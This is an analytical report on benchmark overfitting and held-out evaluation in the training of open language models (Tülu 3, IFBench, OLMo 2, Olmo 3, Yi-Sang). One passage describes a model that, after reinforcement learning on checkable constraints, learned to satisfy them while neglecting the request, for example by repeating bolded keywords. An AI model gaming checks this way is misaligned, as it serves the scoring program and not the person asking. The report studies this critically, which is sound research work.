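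The scoring program looks for a sentence stating the final answer and removes a trailing full stop and any dollar signs around the answer. It compares the remaining text with the correct answer, then uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to check whether the two are equivalent. A correct fraction written with LaTeX commands could fail both checks.

The team had refined these rules on answers from older models, which may not have used LaTeX as much. Nobody could notice the failures in Tülu 3's own answers without looking at its results on the unseen suite. Because its rules are not refined on the new model's answers, an unseen suite can expose a formatting habit but also measure it badly.

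Other results fit the idea that something in the finetuning was responsible. Tülu 3 70B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct start from the same pretrained model. Tülu 3 leads by 6.6 points on MATH but trails by 12.6 on DeepMind Mathematics, so that pretrained model can be finetuned to score higher on DeepMind Mathematics than Tülu 3 does.

But this doesn't show that LaTeX was the reason. Preference tuning might also have improved skills that matter more for competition problems than for the calculations in DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues don't report how many answers the program failed to read. Rescoring the saved answers with a program that understands LaTeX would separate extraction errors from wrong answers without new training.

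### How Tülu 3 compares with Llama and Hermes

On the full development suite, Tülu 3 has a higher average than Llama 3.1 Instruct at both sizes, by about 2 points. Without the safety score, which has no unseen counterpart, the lead is 1.4 points at 8B and 1.2 at 70B. On the unseen suite, Tülu 3 is behind by 3.2 and 4.1 points. (Lambert and colleagues print an average of 36.4 for Llama 8B, but the seven scores they list average 37.4.)

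At both sizes, Tülu 3 beats Llama on GPQA but trails it on the other six unseen benchmarks. It does better than Nous Research's Hermes 3 on nearly all of them. The team takes its position between the two as evidence that the recipe generalises well. That is fair for overall quality, but the change in order between Tülu 3 and Llama from the development suite to the unseen one could also reflect some overfitting to the development suite, or equally Meta's use of some of the unseen benchmarks during development.

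The largest reversal is in responses to general requests. Tülu 3 leads Llama on AlpacaEval 2 by 10.3 points at 8B and 16.4 at 70B, but trails it on HREF by 5.8 and 3.3. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the two tests contain different kinds of request. HREF covers eleven tasks, including summarisation and fact checking, and Tülu 3 70B beats Llama on five of them.

The judges may matter too. On most of its tasks, HREF uses Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to compare each response with one from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. The team chose this judge because it agreed best with human ratings. The complete procedure agreed with people 69.4% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (67%). But a Llama judge might still favour the style of Llama's answers, so this reversal is weaker evidence of overfitting than the persona result, where a program checks the answers.

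### Do models in general overfit to IFEval?

Lambert and colleagues claim that models in general, not just their own, overfit to IFEval. Their evidence is the large difference in scores between the two instruction-following tests.

| Model | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.6 | 26.1 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 24.3 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.0 | 34.5 | 53.5 |
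| Tülu 3 70B | 83.2 | 27.8 | 55.4 |

The new constraints may simply be harder. Making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet is harder for anyone than keeping an answer under a word limit. Tülu 3 points out that the two tests have very similar structures, but their constraints can still differ in difficulty. The score gap between the two tests is also nearly the same for all four models, as it would be if the new test were about 55 points harder for everyone.

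The differences would also be equal if both companies had overfitted to the same degree, so these scores are inconclusive. The persona ablation is much better evidence because it holds the difficulty of both tests constant. It supports the claim for one part of Tülu 3's data, but it can't show what Meta did.

### IFBench, the successor to IFEval-OOD

Several members of the Tülu 3 team continued this work in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, a public benchmark with 58 constraints and 300 prompts. IFBench keeps some constraints from IFEval-OOD, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and adds a category for copying parts of the prompt. One constraint requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

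The researchers built the benchmark much as the Tülu 3 team had built IFEval-OOD, but collected ideas for constraints from people who use language models. The WildChat prompts had never been public, so no model could have been trained on them before the benchmark's release.

Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%, while some models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models strongly overfit to IFEval's constraints. But they also say they deliberately included challenging constraints, so the lower scores could again reflect either overfitting or a harder test.

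After preference tuning, Tülu 3 8B scored 81.1 on IFEval and about 25 on IFBench, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.7 and 31.3. The change in ranking is more useful evidence than the drop in scores, because harder constraints would lower both models' scores but wouldn't by themselves put Qwen ahead. It suggests that the IFEval score overstated Tülu 3's ability relative to Qwen's, although a 6-point difference on IFBench's 300 prompts is only moderately strong evidence.

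Tülu 3's later training stages also helped with the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench. The 8B model's score rose from 20.7 after supervised finetuning to 28.9 in the final version, a gain similar to the one on IFEval-OOD.

### What training on more constraints achieved

If a model trained on 25 kinds of constraint learns mainly those 25, a natural remedy is to train it on more kinds. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 training constraints that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench. They combined these and IFEval's constraints with prompts from Tülu 3's finetuning data, often putting several constraints in one prompt. They then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewarded the model for the constraints its answers satisfied.

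Training the preference-tuned Tülu 3 8B this way raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. (The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for the trained model, but its results tables list that score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.) The gains of 11.1 and 19.1 points give a transfer ratio of 1.7. This contrasts sharply with the persona data, although the training method changed along with the constraints.

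In one experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of IFEval's own constraints by adding between 5 and 25 of them to the 29 new constraints, which they always trained on. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, but the number added had less effect on the IFBench score. Training on a benchmark's constraints helps most with that benchmark, even when the rest of the training data is varied.

Models also learned some constraints only for the number ranges in their training data. In another experiment, a training prompt might set a maximum of between 20 and 40 sentences, while the test set a maximum of between 1 and 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did as well as the latter or better. This suggests that data like Tülu 3's could easily be improved by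 widening the ranges, without adding new kinds of constraint.

Developers would sometimes choose a different training method if they used IFEval rather than IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues compared two ways of training the preference-tuned Tülu model on the same prompts. Reinforcement learning beat further preference tuning by 10.0 points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench. In each of three model families, training an already finetuned model gave the higher IFEval score, while training the base model to reason before answering gave the higher IFBench score.

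The researchers consulted IFBench throughout these experiments, so it is not an unseen benchmark for this training recipe. They also wrote the training and test constraints as parts of one taxonomy, and designed the training constraints to teach skills that IFBench tests, such as counting and copying. Success on IFBench therefore shows that a model can generalize from one set of program-checkable constraints to another. It is weaker evidence that the model will follow the many instructions that no short program can check.

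### A good transfer ratio with a worse model

The training also did harm that neither instruction-following test could detect. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which judges answers to general requests, fell by more than a third, from 33.5 to 21.3, although Pyatkin and colleagues call the harm to other evaluations slight. Its MMLU score fell by 2.3 points and its GSM8K score by 1.1.

The model had learned to satisfy constraints at the expense of the request. In one example, the model was asked how far a flower shop should lower its prices to maximise profit, using certain keywords and at least 972 words. It repeated the keywords in bold over and over. When GPT-4.1 judged how well answers met the original request without the constraints, it rated the model's answers lower after the training than before.

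IFEval and IFBench both reward this behaviour because their programs check only the constraints. An unseen benchmark that uses the same scoring method as the development benchmark can't expose a fault in that method, although it can expose a gain that depends on particular questions. AlpacaEval 2 exposed the problem because it scores answers differently.

Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second reward for general quality. An answer that earned a positive reward for its constraints gained another point if a separate model rated its quality highly, and lost half a point otherwise. The new model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. It recovered most of the lost quality but kept less than a quarter of the IFBench gain. This suggests that much of the original gain depended on neglecting the request, though a shorter training run may also have contributed.

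### Where IFBench stands in 2026

The scores below 50% are now out of date. Artificial Analysis, which independently tests language models, added IFBench to its Intelligence Index in August 2025. On 11 May 2026, Ai2 reported that Grok 4.20 had reached 82.9% and GPT-5.5 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54 and 59%. Ai2 argued that the benchmark had not saturated, meaning that it could still be used to distinguish between strong models.

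Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation", though it still runs the test on new models. The two judgements are mostly compatible, because the scores in May covered a wide range but the best ones were close together. The best scores have hardly risen since, and the highest on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is 83.3%. Artificial Analysis uses 294 questions, so the random choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 2 points, which is too large for the test to rank the leading models reliably.

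In May, IFBench scores clustered by developer and did not follow the overall index. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the index but far behind Grok on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributes this to what developers choose to train, since precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of work on coding or tool use. If he is right, a high score partly reflects the developer's work on this skill, but it doesn't show whether the developer used constraints like those in IFBench. The IFBench constraints and the 29 training constraints have been public since 2025.

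Researchers now often use IFBench as a standard benchmark rather than an unseen one. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports both IFBench and IFEval scores for a new training method. To test generalisation, it adds FollowBench, in which a language model judges whether responses meet constraints that a program can't check.

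## What OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 show for pretraining data

Tülu 3 used separate development and unseen benchmarks to test choices of finetuning data. For OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, Ai2 did the same with pretraining and midtraining data, which account for nearly all of a model's training. The evidence is less direct than for Tülu 3, because most of it comes from comparing finished models that differ in more than their data.

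### OLMo 2's gains over earlier models

Walsh and colleagues compare base models on ten benchmarks. They consulted six during development: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, DROP, WinoGrande (a test of common sense) and Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine). They held out the other four: AGIEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA (a general-knowledge quiz).

The OLMo 2 paper concludes that gains on the development benchmarks "largely translate" to the unseen suite, but it gives no calculation. One way to test the claim is to compare OLMo 2 7B with Ai2's previous 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 7B 0424. The table also includes DCLM 7B, a model from the DataComp-LM project, which supplied 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining data.

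| Benchmark | OLMo 7B 0424 | DCLM 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Gain over 0424 | Gain over DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.3 | 64.4 | 63.7 | +9.4 | −0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.9 | 79.8 | 79.8 | +12.9 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | 80.1 | 82.3 | 83.8 | +3.7 | +1.5 |
| WinoGrande | 73.6 | 77.3 | 77.2 | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 28.8 | 36.9 | +7.3 | +8.1 |
| DROP | 50.0 | 39.3 | 60.9 | +10.9 | +21.6 |
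| **Development average** | 59.1 | 62.0 | 67.1 | +8.0 | +5.1 |
| AGIEval | 43.9 | 47.5 | 50.4 | +6.5 | +2.9 |
| GSM8K | 27.7 | 46.1 | 67.5 | +39.8 | +21.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 22.1 | 31.3 | 31.0 | +8.9 | −0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 58.8 | 72.1 | 78.0 | +19.2 | +5.9 |
| **Unseen average** | 38.1 | 49.3 | 56.7 | +18.6 | +7.5 |
| **Unseen average without GSM8K** | 41.6 | 50.3 | 53.1 | +11.5 | +2.8 |

Every score rose from OLMo 7B 0424 to OLMo 2, and the unseen average rose by more than the development average. Over half of the unseen gain comes from GSM8K. That benchmark was only partly held out, and its training questions were in the midtraining data. Without GSM8K, the unseen gain is still larger than the development gain, with a transfer ratio of 1.4, so the claim holds for this pair of models.

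But the ratio depends heavily on which earlier model is the baseline. OLMo 7B 0424 scored 5.3 points lower than the first OLMo 7B on TriviaQA, even though it scored 26 points higher on MMLU. (Walsh and colleagues say that Ai2 concentrated on key tasks such as MMLU for that release.) Part of OLMo 2's 19-point gain on TriviaQA therefore made up for that earlier loss. Measured from the first OLMo 7B, the gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both test factual knowledge, are much closer, at 13.9 and 12.1 points.

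The comparison also can't show which data choice carried over to unseen benchmarks, because Ai2 changed much besides the data. OLMo 2 used 1.8 times as much computation as OLMo 7B 0424. It also had a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), new starting values for its parameters and several changes to stabilise training. Its final weights were an average from three midtraining runs. In a small test, the new tokenizer alone raised the average on one group of benchmarks by 0.8 points.

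DCLM 7B is a more useful baseline in one respect, because OLMo 2 took most of its pretraining text from the same collection. The two models score within 1.5 points of each other on four of the six development benchmarks. Nearly all of OLMo 2's gain over DCLM 7B on these benchmarks comes from DROP and Natural Questions. The transfer ratio without GSM8K falls to 0.6.

There is reason to doubt the 21.6-point gain on DROP. OLMo 2's midtraining data included FLAN, from which the team had removed text that matched its benchmarks. Ai2 used the same version of FLAN for Olmo 3, but this time Ettinger and colleagues removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples from FLAN and other sources. OLMo 2 had therefore probably been trained on DROP's own questions. No benchmark in the unseen suite is a close counterpart to DROP, so the suite could not show how much of the gain was specific to DROP.

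### The call for developers to declare their benchmarks

Walsh and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the held-out benchmarks were also unseen for the other models in their comparison. They ask developers to keep some evaluation tasks unseen and identify them, and to state clearly which tasks they monitor during development.

The second request would help even if a developer withheld nothing. If two developers published the lists of benchmarks they consulted, anyone could compare their models on benchmarks that appear on neither list. At present, a model may lead on a benchmark because its developer used that benchmark to choose data, and readers usually cannot tell.

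### The benchmarks behind Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built a larger suite called OlmoBaseEval. It contains 43 tasks, over four times as many as they had used for OLMo 2, and has three parts:

- **Base Easy** is for small experiments, with models of less than about 1 billion parameters. It scores them in bits per byte.
- **Base Main** is for midtraining and the final pretraining run. It scores the answers that models actually choose or write.
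- **Held-out** consists of MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, LBPP and BigBenchHard.

The team grouped the development tasks by how similarly they rank models. It collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models built by other developers and used a program to repeatedly merge the tasks or groups with the most similar scores. The team then moved some tasks by hand so that each group had a single format. This produced six groups: mathematics, code, filling in missing code, multiple-choice questions on science and technology, other multiple-choice questions, and a mixed group called GenQA, which includes reading comprehension and short factual answers.

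A large suite protects against some overfitting. Base Main's code score averages seven components, so a data source that improves only HumanEval raises the average by a seventh of that gain. But averaging doesn't help when many tasks share the same weakness. The results for the two multiple-choice groups list 16 scores, and data that only teaches a model to pick lettered options could raise all of them. MMLU-Pro, their counterpart in the held-out suite, also has lettered options, so the same data could raise its score too.

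### How the mixing procedure optimises for benchmarks

Ettinger and colleagues set the proportions of Olmo 3's pretraining data with the automated search described earlier, which uses a swarm of small proxy models to predict the benchmark scores of untried mixes. The proxies are trained on random mixes centred on the data's natural proportions. The search needs about five proxies per data domain, or about 120 for 24 domains.

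Let wᵢ be the share of domain i in the mix, and fⱼ(w) the predicted bits per byte on task j. With m tasks, the search minimises

(f₁(w) + f₂(w) + … + fₘ(w))/m,

subject to wᵢ·T ≤ c·Nᵢ for every domain. T is the planned length of training in tokens, Nᵢ is the number of tokens available in the domain, and c is the largest number of times the team is willing to repeat them, roughly 4 to 7. A domain with 100 billion tokens, repeated at most 7 times, can fill no more than 12% of a 6-trillion-token mix.

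Data teams keep revising their sources during the search for a mix, and training a new swarm for every revision would take a lot of compute. The team therefore freezes the proportions it has already found and treats the whole existing mix as a single domain. With 24 new domains, there are only 25 shares to set, however many domains the earlier mix contains. For Olmo 3, this took three rounds: first the topics of web pages and the balance between sources, then programming languages, then the topics of scientific PDFs.

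The resulting mix contains much more web text about science, mathematics and software than the natural distribution, and more Python relative to Java. The team tested the web mix by training 1-billion-parameter models on it and on the natural distribution. The optimised mix improved the average score across 54 tasks by 0.056 bits per byte, which roughly doubles the probability of the correct text for a 20-byte answer. Scores got worse on 13 tasks, none by more than 0.035 bits per byte.

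This test shows that the proxies' predictions held for a larger model. It doesn't show whether the search overfitted to its benchmarks, because the test used the same kind of development tasks. When the team used development suites that emphasised question answering, mathematics or code, the search produced mixes that favoured those skills. The procedure should do this, but as a result any bias in the choice of benchmarks also ends up in the data. The team could have tested for this with little compute by running the four held-out benchmarks, also in bits per byte, on the two 1-billion-parameter models after release.

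### Quality scores and leaked questions

The search sets the share of each web topic, and a separate step decides which pages to use within each topic. A classifier ranks the pages by quality, and the team repeats the best ones. In one example, the team discards the lowest-ranked 40% of pages and uses the top 5% seven times.

Repeating high-scoring pages could amplify contamination. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, found that the classifiers that developers use to select web text tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores. If Olmo 3's classifier does the same, a web page containing benchmark questions is more likely than most to appear several times in the training data.

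Ettinger and colleagues focused decontamination on midtraining and the stage after it, because earlier research suggests that models memorise most near the end of training. This focus is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much benchmark text the pretraining data contains, including text from the unseen benchmarks.

### From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues tested OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 on the same suite. The table pairs the development averages with the held-out benchmarks.

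| Benchmark | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Change | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (development) | 41.7 | 54.7 | +13.0 | 53.9 | 61.9 | +8.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) | 16.2 | 23.7 | +7.5 | 22.0 | 29.6 | +7.6 |
| Code (development) | 10.4 | 30.7 | +20.3 | 20.5 | 39.7 | +19.2 |
| LBPP (unseen) | 3.1 | 17.1 | +14.0 | 8.2 | 21.8 | +13.6 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology (development) | 64.6 | 66.4 | +1.8 | 75.3 | 74.5 | −0.8 |
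| Multiple choice, other (development) | 75.2 | 78.2 | +3.0 | 84.2 | 85.6 | +1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (unseen) | 33.1 | 37.3 | +4.2 | 46.9 | 49.7 | +2.8 |
| GenQA (development) | 72.4 | 72.5 | +0.1 | 79.1 | 79.8 | +0.7 |
| BigBenchHard (unseen) | 49.6 | 63.5 | +13.9 | 64.6 | 77.6 | +13.0 |

All four held-out scores rose from OLMo 2 to Olmo 3 at both sizes, which is good evidence that Olmo 3 is the better base model and that its development gains are not mainly due to luck or leaked answers. More training tokens don't explain the gains at 32B, because Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens and OLMo 2 32B on about 6.1 trillion. The architectures are also similar, although Olmo 3 can process longer texts. Better data is therefore the most likely reason for most of the improvement, but the table doesn't show which data.

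For code, the transfer ratio is about 0.7 at both sizes. LBPP has only 161 problems, so each gain has a standard error of roughly 3 points, but gains of around 14 points are clearly real. LBPP is also so hard that OLMo 2 7B solved almost none of it, which could lower the ratio even without overfitting.

The mathematics ratio is 0.58 at 7B and 0.95 at 32B. The development average at 7B combines gains of 20.9 points on MATH, 8.4 on GSM8K and 9.8 on GSM Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K. Dividing the DeepMind Mathematics gain by the MATH gain alone gives a ratio of 0.36. Some of the MATH gain is probably specific to that benchmark, because the midtraining data included many problems modelled on MATH's training examples. The ratio may also be low because the two tests cover different mathematics.

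For knowledge, MMLU-Pro scores rose slightly more than the multiple-choice averages. The gains are small, but they show no sign of overfitting. No development group specifically tests reasoning, so BigBenchHard has no obvious counterpart among the development benchmarks. Its gain of 13 to 14 points is encouraging, but the benchmark was not fully unseen, because the team also judged midtraining mixes with a post-training suite that includes it.

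The table also does not show that Olmo 3 7B scored 10.4 points lower than OLMo 2 7B on Jeopardy, a quiz benchmark, and 4.8 points lower on Natural Questions. The GenQA average stayed level because of gains elsewhere, including 10.0 points on DROP. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of general knowledge and attribute it to the emphasis on science and technology.

Olmo 3's development suite showed this weakness, but nothing in its held-out suite would have. OLMo 2's held-out suite included TriviaQA, which tests factual recall without answer options, but Olmo 3's does not. The score on MMLU-Pro, the only benchmark in Olmo 3's held-out suite aimed at knowledge, rose.

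### Why other developers' scores are hard to interpret

Olmo 3 7B might have overfitted in mathematics. It leads Llama 3.1 8B by 17.8 points on the development average but trails it by 0.4 on DeepMind Mathematics. Olmo 3 32B almost matches Llama 3.1 70B on the development average but trails it by 10.7 points on DeepMind Mathematics.

Gaperon 8B, another model in the same comparison, shows why this is weak evidence. It belongs to a family of French and English models from Inria, a French public research institute. Its development average in mathematics is 16.9, the lowest of the twelve models in its size group. Yet it scores 34.1 on DeepMind Mathematics, higher than every other model in the group except Qwen3 8B. Both measures cover school mathematics, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

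Godey and colleagues list "DeepMind's Maths" among the specialised datasets in Gaperon's training data. This is almost certainly the benchmark's own training material. It is also the most likely explanation for the score that Ettinger and colleagues measured, though Gaperon's developers don't make that connection. The model would have trained on the benchmark's own types of question, with little benefit for GSM8K or MATH.

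Gaperon 24B fits this explanation. Its development average of 20.7 is better than the 8B model's, but it scores only 28.3 on DeepMind Mathematics. The 8B model trained on 4 trillion tokens and the 24B model on 2 trillion, so the smaller model may have seen more of these problems.

Direct contamination is a less likely cause. Godey and colleagues trained some versions of Gaperon, called Garlic, on the test sets of popular benchmarks. The Olmo 3 results list the model only as "Gaperon 8B", but its low scores on MMLU and GSM8K suggest that it was not a Garlic model, since those reached competitive scores.

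The Garlic models also did well on benchmarks left out of the final training stage. Training on the test questions of some benchmarks may therefore raise scores on others, perhaps by teaching formats they share. So a developer could withhold a benchmark completely and still get a misleadingly high score on it.

None of this was improper, because Godey and colleagues published their data sources and DeepMind Mathematics was an unseen benchmark only in Ai2's comparison. Since they disclosed the dataset, readers can discount the score. Meta has not published Llama's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether Llama's lead over Olmo 3 has a similar cause.

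### Midtraining choices without unseen scores

Comparisons within one project avoid this problem, and the Olmo 3 team made many of them during midtraining. It tested individual sources in microanneals and then ran five rounds of full-length tests of complete 100-billion-token mixes. Between the first and last rounds, the mathematics average rose from 47.4 to 57.1 and the code average from 23.4 to 27.7. The team also tried mixes that heavily favoured one group of skills. A mix rich in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 3.5 points higher in mathematics than the final mix, but 7.8 points lower on the non-science multiple-choice questions.

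All the scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for these comparisons come from development benchmarks. A column labelled BigBenchHard, in a table of scores after each stage of training, would be an exception, but it is almost certainly mislabelled. Its final value for Olmo 3 7B is 89.2, which is the model's ARC score in the main results, where its BigBenchHard score is 63.5.

The development scores provide some evidence about narrow gains, because the team measured the effect of most mathematics sources on two benchmarks. The next table gives the gains from microanneals on four sources in the final mix, over the model before each microanneal.

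| Source | Content | Gain on MATH | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2's mathematics data | Mostly synthetic, with GSM8K as the main measure of success | +10.4 | +38.2 |
| TinyMATH | New problems modelled on MATH's training questions | +13.2 | +13.9 |
| CraneMath | Rewritten mathematical web pages | +18.5 | +27.4 |
| MegaMatt | Rewritten mathematical web pages | +8.0 | +13.0 |

The rewritten web pages raised GSM8K scores about 1.5 times as much as MATH scores. The data developed with GSM8K raised GSM8K scores 3.7 times as much as MATH scores, while the data modelled on MATH raised both about equally. Compared with the web pages, each of these two sources therefore favoured the benchmark that guided it. Both also improved scores on the other benchmark considerably, so the model learned more than one style of question from them. This comparison is only a rough indication because it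 covers four sources and the amounts of data differed between runs.

Ettinger and colleagues reserved question-and-answer data for stages after pretraining, partly because it can raise evaluation scores out of proportion to its value and could obscure what other sources contribute.

They also tested decontamination by comparing two full midtraining runs, one on the cleaned mix and one on the original. Removing the overlapping text substantially lowered the scores on DROP, MATH and SQuAD, another reading benchmark. GSM8K had leaked completely, but its score was higher after cleaning. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same pattern and suggested it arose because the leaked questions were in a different format from the test.

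Ettinger and colleagues recognise two possible explanations for the lower DROP score. The model trained on cleaned data may have lost the chance to memorise answers, or it may have lost useful practice, because the team removed training questions as well as test questions. An unseen reading benchmark could help distinguish them. If the model's score on that benchmark also fell after cleaning, training on the removed examples had improved some general reading skill.

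Anyone could still collect much of this evidence by running the held-out benchmarks on the checkpoints Ai2 has released from the end of each stage. On the development suite, Olmo 3 7B led OLMo 2 7B in mathematics by 10.8 points after pretraining and by 18.1 after midtraining. Comparing the two models on DeepMind Mathematics after each stage would show whether the pretraining gain or the midtraining gain carried over better.

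### A separate pair for long documents

After midtraining, Olmo 3 has one more stage, in which it learns to handle texts of up to about 65,000 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues used different benchmarks for this stage. They used RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding one fact in a long text, to guide their decisions. The unseen suite was HELMET, which also includes tasks such as summarisation.

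The pair of benchmarks suits this data because the data could have raised the RULER score without making the model much better at using long documents. The team added synthetic questions to long scientific papers, and some of these questions ask how many times a common word occurs. RULER also includes tasks that require counting.

The final scores show no sign that Ai2 fitted its data to RULER much more closely than other developers did. If it had, its models should have ranked lower on HELMET than on RULER. Among the six smaller models that Ai2 tested at 65,000 tokens, Olmo 3 7B ranked third on both benchmarks. Olmo 3 32B ranked fourth of five on RULER and third on HELMET.

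This evidence is weakened by the overlap between RULER and HELMET, although Ettinger and colleagues say the shared tasks are mostly easy ones on which models get nearly perfect scores. Other developers may also have tuned their models on RULER. The experiments that justified each part of the recipe, including the synthetic questions, were scored on RULER, so HELMET tests only the recipe as a whole.

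### No named unseen suite for the finished models

Ettinger and colleagues describe another suite for Olmo 3's chat and reasoning models, covering mathematics, reasoning, code, instruction following, knowledge and general requests. The team used it to choose data, learning rates and checkpoints. They don't name an unseen counterpart, and the suite includes GPQA and AGIEval English, which were unseen benchmarks for Tülu 3. The team also used informal "vibe tests", in which researchers put questions to candidate models and judged the answers themselves.

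Publishing the suite meets half of Walsh and colleagues' request, since readers know which benchmarks the team monitored. But because the team monitored these benchmarks, the finished models' scores on them are development scores.

The gap matters most for instruction following, where Ai2 had already found overfitting. In one experiment, the team started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added persona data for precise instructions, regenerated with a method similar to Tülu 3's. The IFEval score rose from 35.7 to 70.4. MMLU also rose by 11.7 points, so the data helped with more than instruction following. In Tülu 3, a similar gain had not carried over at all to the unseen IFEval-OOD. The published results of the new experiment don't include IFBench, the successor to IFEval-OOD, so they don't show whether the model learned to follow unfamiliar constraints.

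The results for the finished models do include IFBench, but it was not unseen, because the reinforcement learning data included constraints from IFEval and from IFBench's own training set. When the team continued this training for three more weeks to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the IFEval score rose from 89.0 to 93.8 and the IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1, while AlpacaEval 2 fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Tülu 3 had also followed constraints better but scored lower on general answers after similar training. Measuring how much of the 20-point gain on IFBench extends to the instructions people actually give would require a benchmark with new constraints and a different way of judging answers.

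## What other data projects found with withheld benchmarks

Developers outside Ai2 have also used one list of benchmarks to choose training data and another to test the result. They usually call the development suite "held-in" and the unseen suite "held-out".

### Yi-Sang, a Korean reasoning dataset

Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, describe Yi-Sang, a dataset that began as 5.79 million Korean prompts people had posted on the web. The model Qwen3-32B answered them with its reasoning written out. Training on all the usable answers would have cost too much, so the team ran more than 100 ablations to find a better subset. It chose 260,000 examples and used them to finetune nine models with 4 to 35 billion parameters.

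The ablations used three held-in benchmarks, plus a fourth for medical data. The team ran the five held-out benchmarks only once, after all the ablations and the final training. The table gives the average gain across the nine models, calculated from their published scores before and after training.

| Skill | Held-in benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge | KMMLU-Redux +24.1 | KMMLU-Hard +22.0, KMMLU-Pro +10.1 |
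| Mathematics | MATH in Korean +24.6, AIME 2024 in Korean +24.5 | KSM +31.1 |
| Korean language and culture | HAE-RAE Bench +13.2 | CLIcK +10.2, KoBALT-700 +7.7 |
| **Average of the scores** | **+21.6** | **+16.2** |

(AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the two translated sets together make up one held-in benchmark, MCLM. KSM contains problems from Korean competitions.)

The transfer ratio is 0.75. Some of the gain on both lists probably comes from learning the answer format, because the scoring program marks an answer wrong unless the model puts it in a LaTeX box. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 24.4 on KMMLU-Redux, less than half the score of the 7-billion-parameter version. Leaving out the two models with the most suspicious starting scores lowers both averages but barely changes the ratio.

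Son and colleagues acknowledge that gains were larger on the held-in benchmarks. They plot each gain against the model's starting score and say the difference arises because models with higher starting scores gain less and because the held-out tests are harder.

These reasons imply opposite effects. The average starting score was 41.0 on the held-in benchmarks and 28.6 on the held-out ones, so if low scores leave more room for improvement, the held-out gains should have been larger. A straight line fitted to the held-in gains predicts a gain of about 27 points from a starting score of 28.6, but the actual gain was 16 points.

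Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern within the held-out list either. KSM had the lowest starting scores and the largest gain, and KMMLU-Hard started lower than KMMLU-Pro and gained twice as much. The tests' subjects seem to matter more. The final mix consists of mathematics, code, science and exam questions, which would help most with competition problems and exams.

KMMLU-Redux and KMMLU-Hard are both selections from KMMLU, a Korean counterpart of MMLU, and may share questions. A gain on both is therefore weak evidence of broader knowledge. KMMLU-Pro uses questions from professional licensing exams and is a better test. The gain on it was only 0.42 times the gain on KMMLU-Redux. The exam data may have matched KMMLU closely, or the model may have learned little law and medicine from it.

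### Is repeated use of held-in scores a "near-optimal compromise"?

Son and colleagues accept that repeatedly retraining on refined data could gradually overfit the held-in benchmarks. They defend the practice as "a necessary and near-optimal compromise", because nobody could decide what to put in the dataset without some measure of progress, but they still want developers to keep a list of held-out benchmarks. Their models improved on all the benchmarks, including the unseen ones, and they conclude from this that their procedure generalises.

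The claim that the researchers' procedure is necessary is hard to dispute, since developers have to compare data somehow. But the researchers don't compare it with any other procedure, such as one that uses fewer scores, so they have no evidence that it is near-optimal.

The results are also less uniform than the paper suggests. It reports only two drops in performance, each of less than two points, but its own results include four drops larger than the standard errors can explain, two on each list. The largest model lost 5.1 points on HAE-RAE Bench and 5.7 on CLIcK, where it had been particularly strong before training. The ablations did not show these drops because the team ran them on two smaller models, both of which ended with higher HAE-RAE scores.

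The largest Yi-Sang model's lead over QwQ-32B, its strongest competitor from another developer, also shrinks, from an average of 5.8 points on the held-in benchmarks to 0.2 on the held-out ones. (The paper prints an overall average of 59.6 for QwQ-32B, but the nine scores it lists average 61.7.) The mathematics competition scores have standard errors of roughly 9 to 14 points, so the change in the lead could be due to chance.

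The biggest limitation is that the held-out scores compare a finetuned model with the same model before finetuning. Almost any large set of good worked answers would probably have raised those scores, so they are weak evidence that the team's 100 ablations picked the right data. Testing that would require running the held-out benchmarks on models trained on the rejected mixes.

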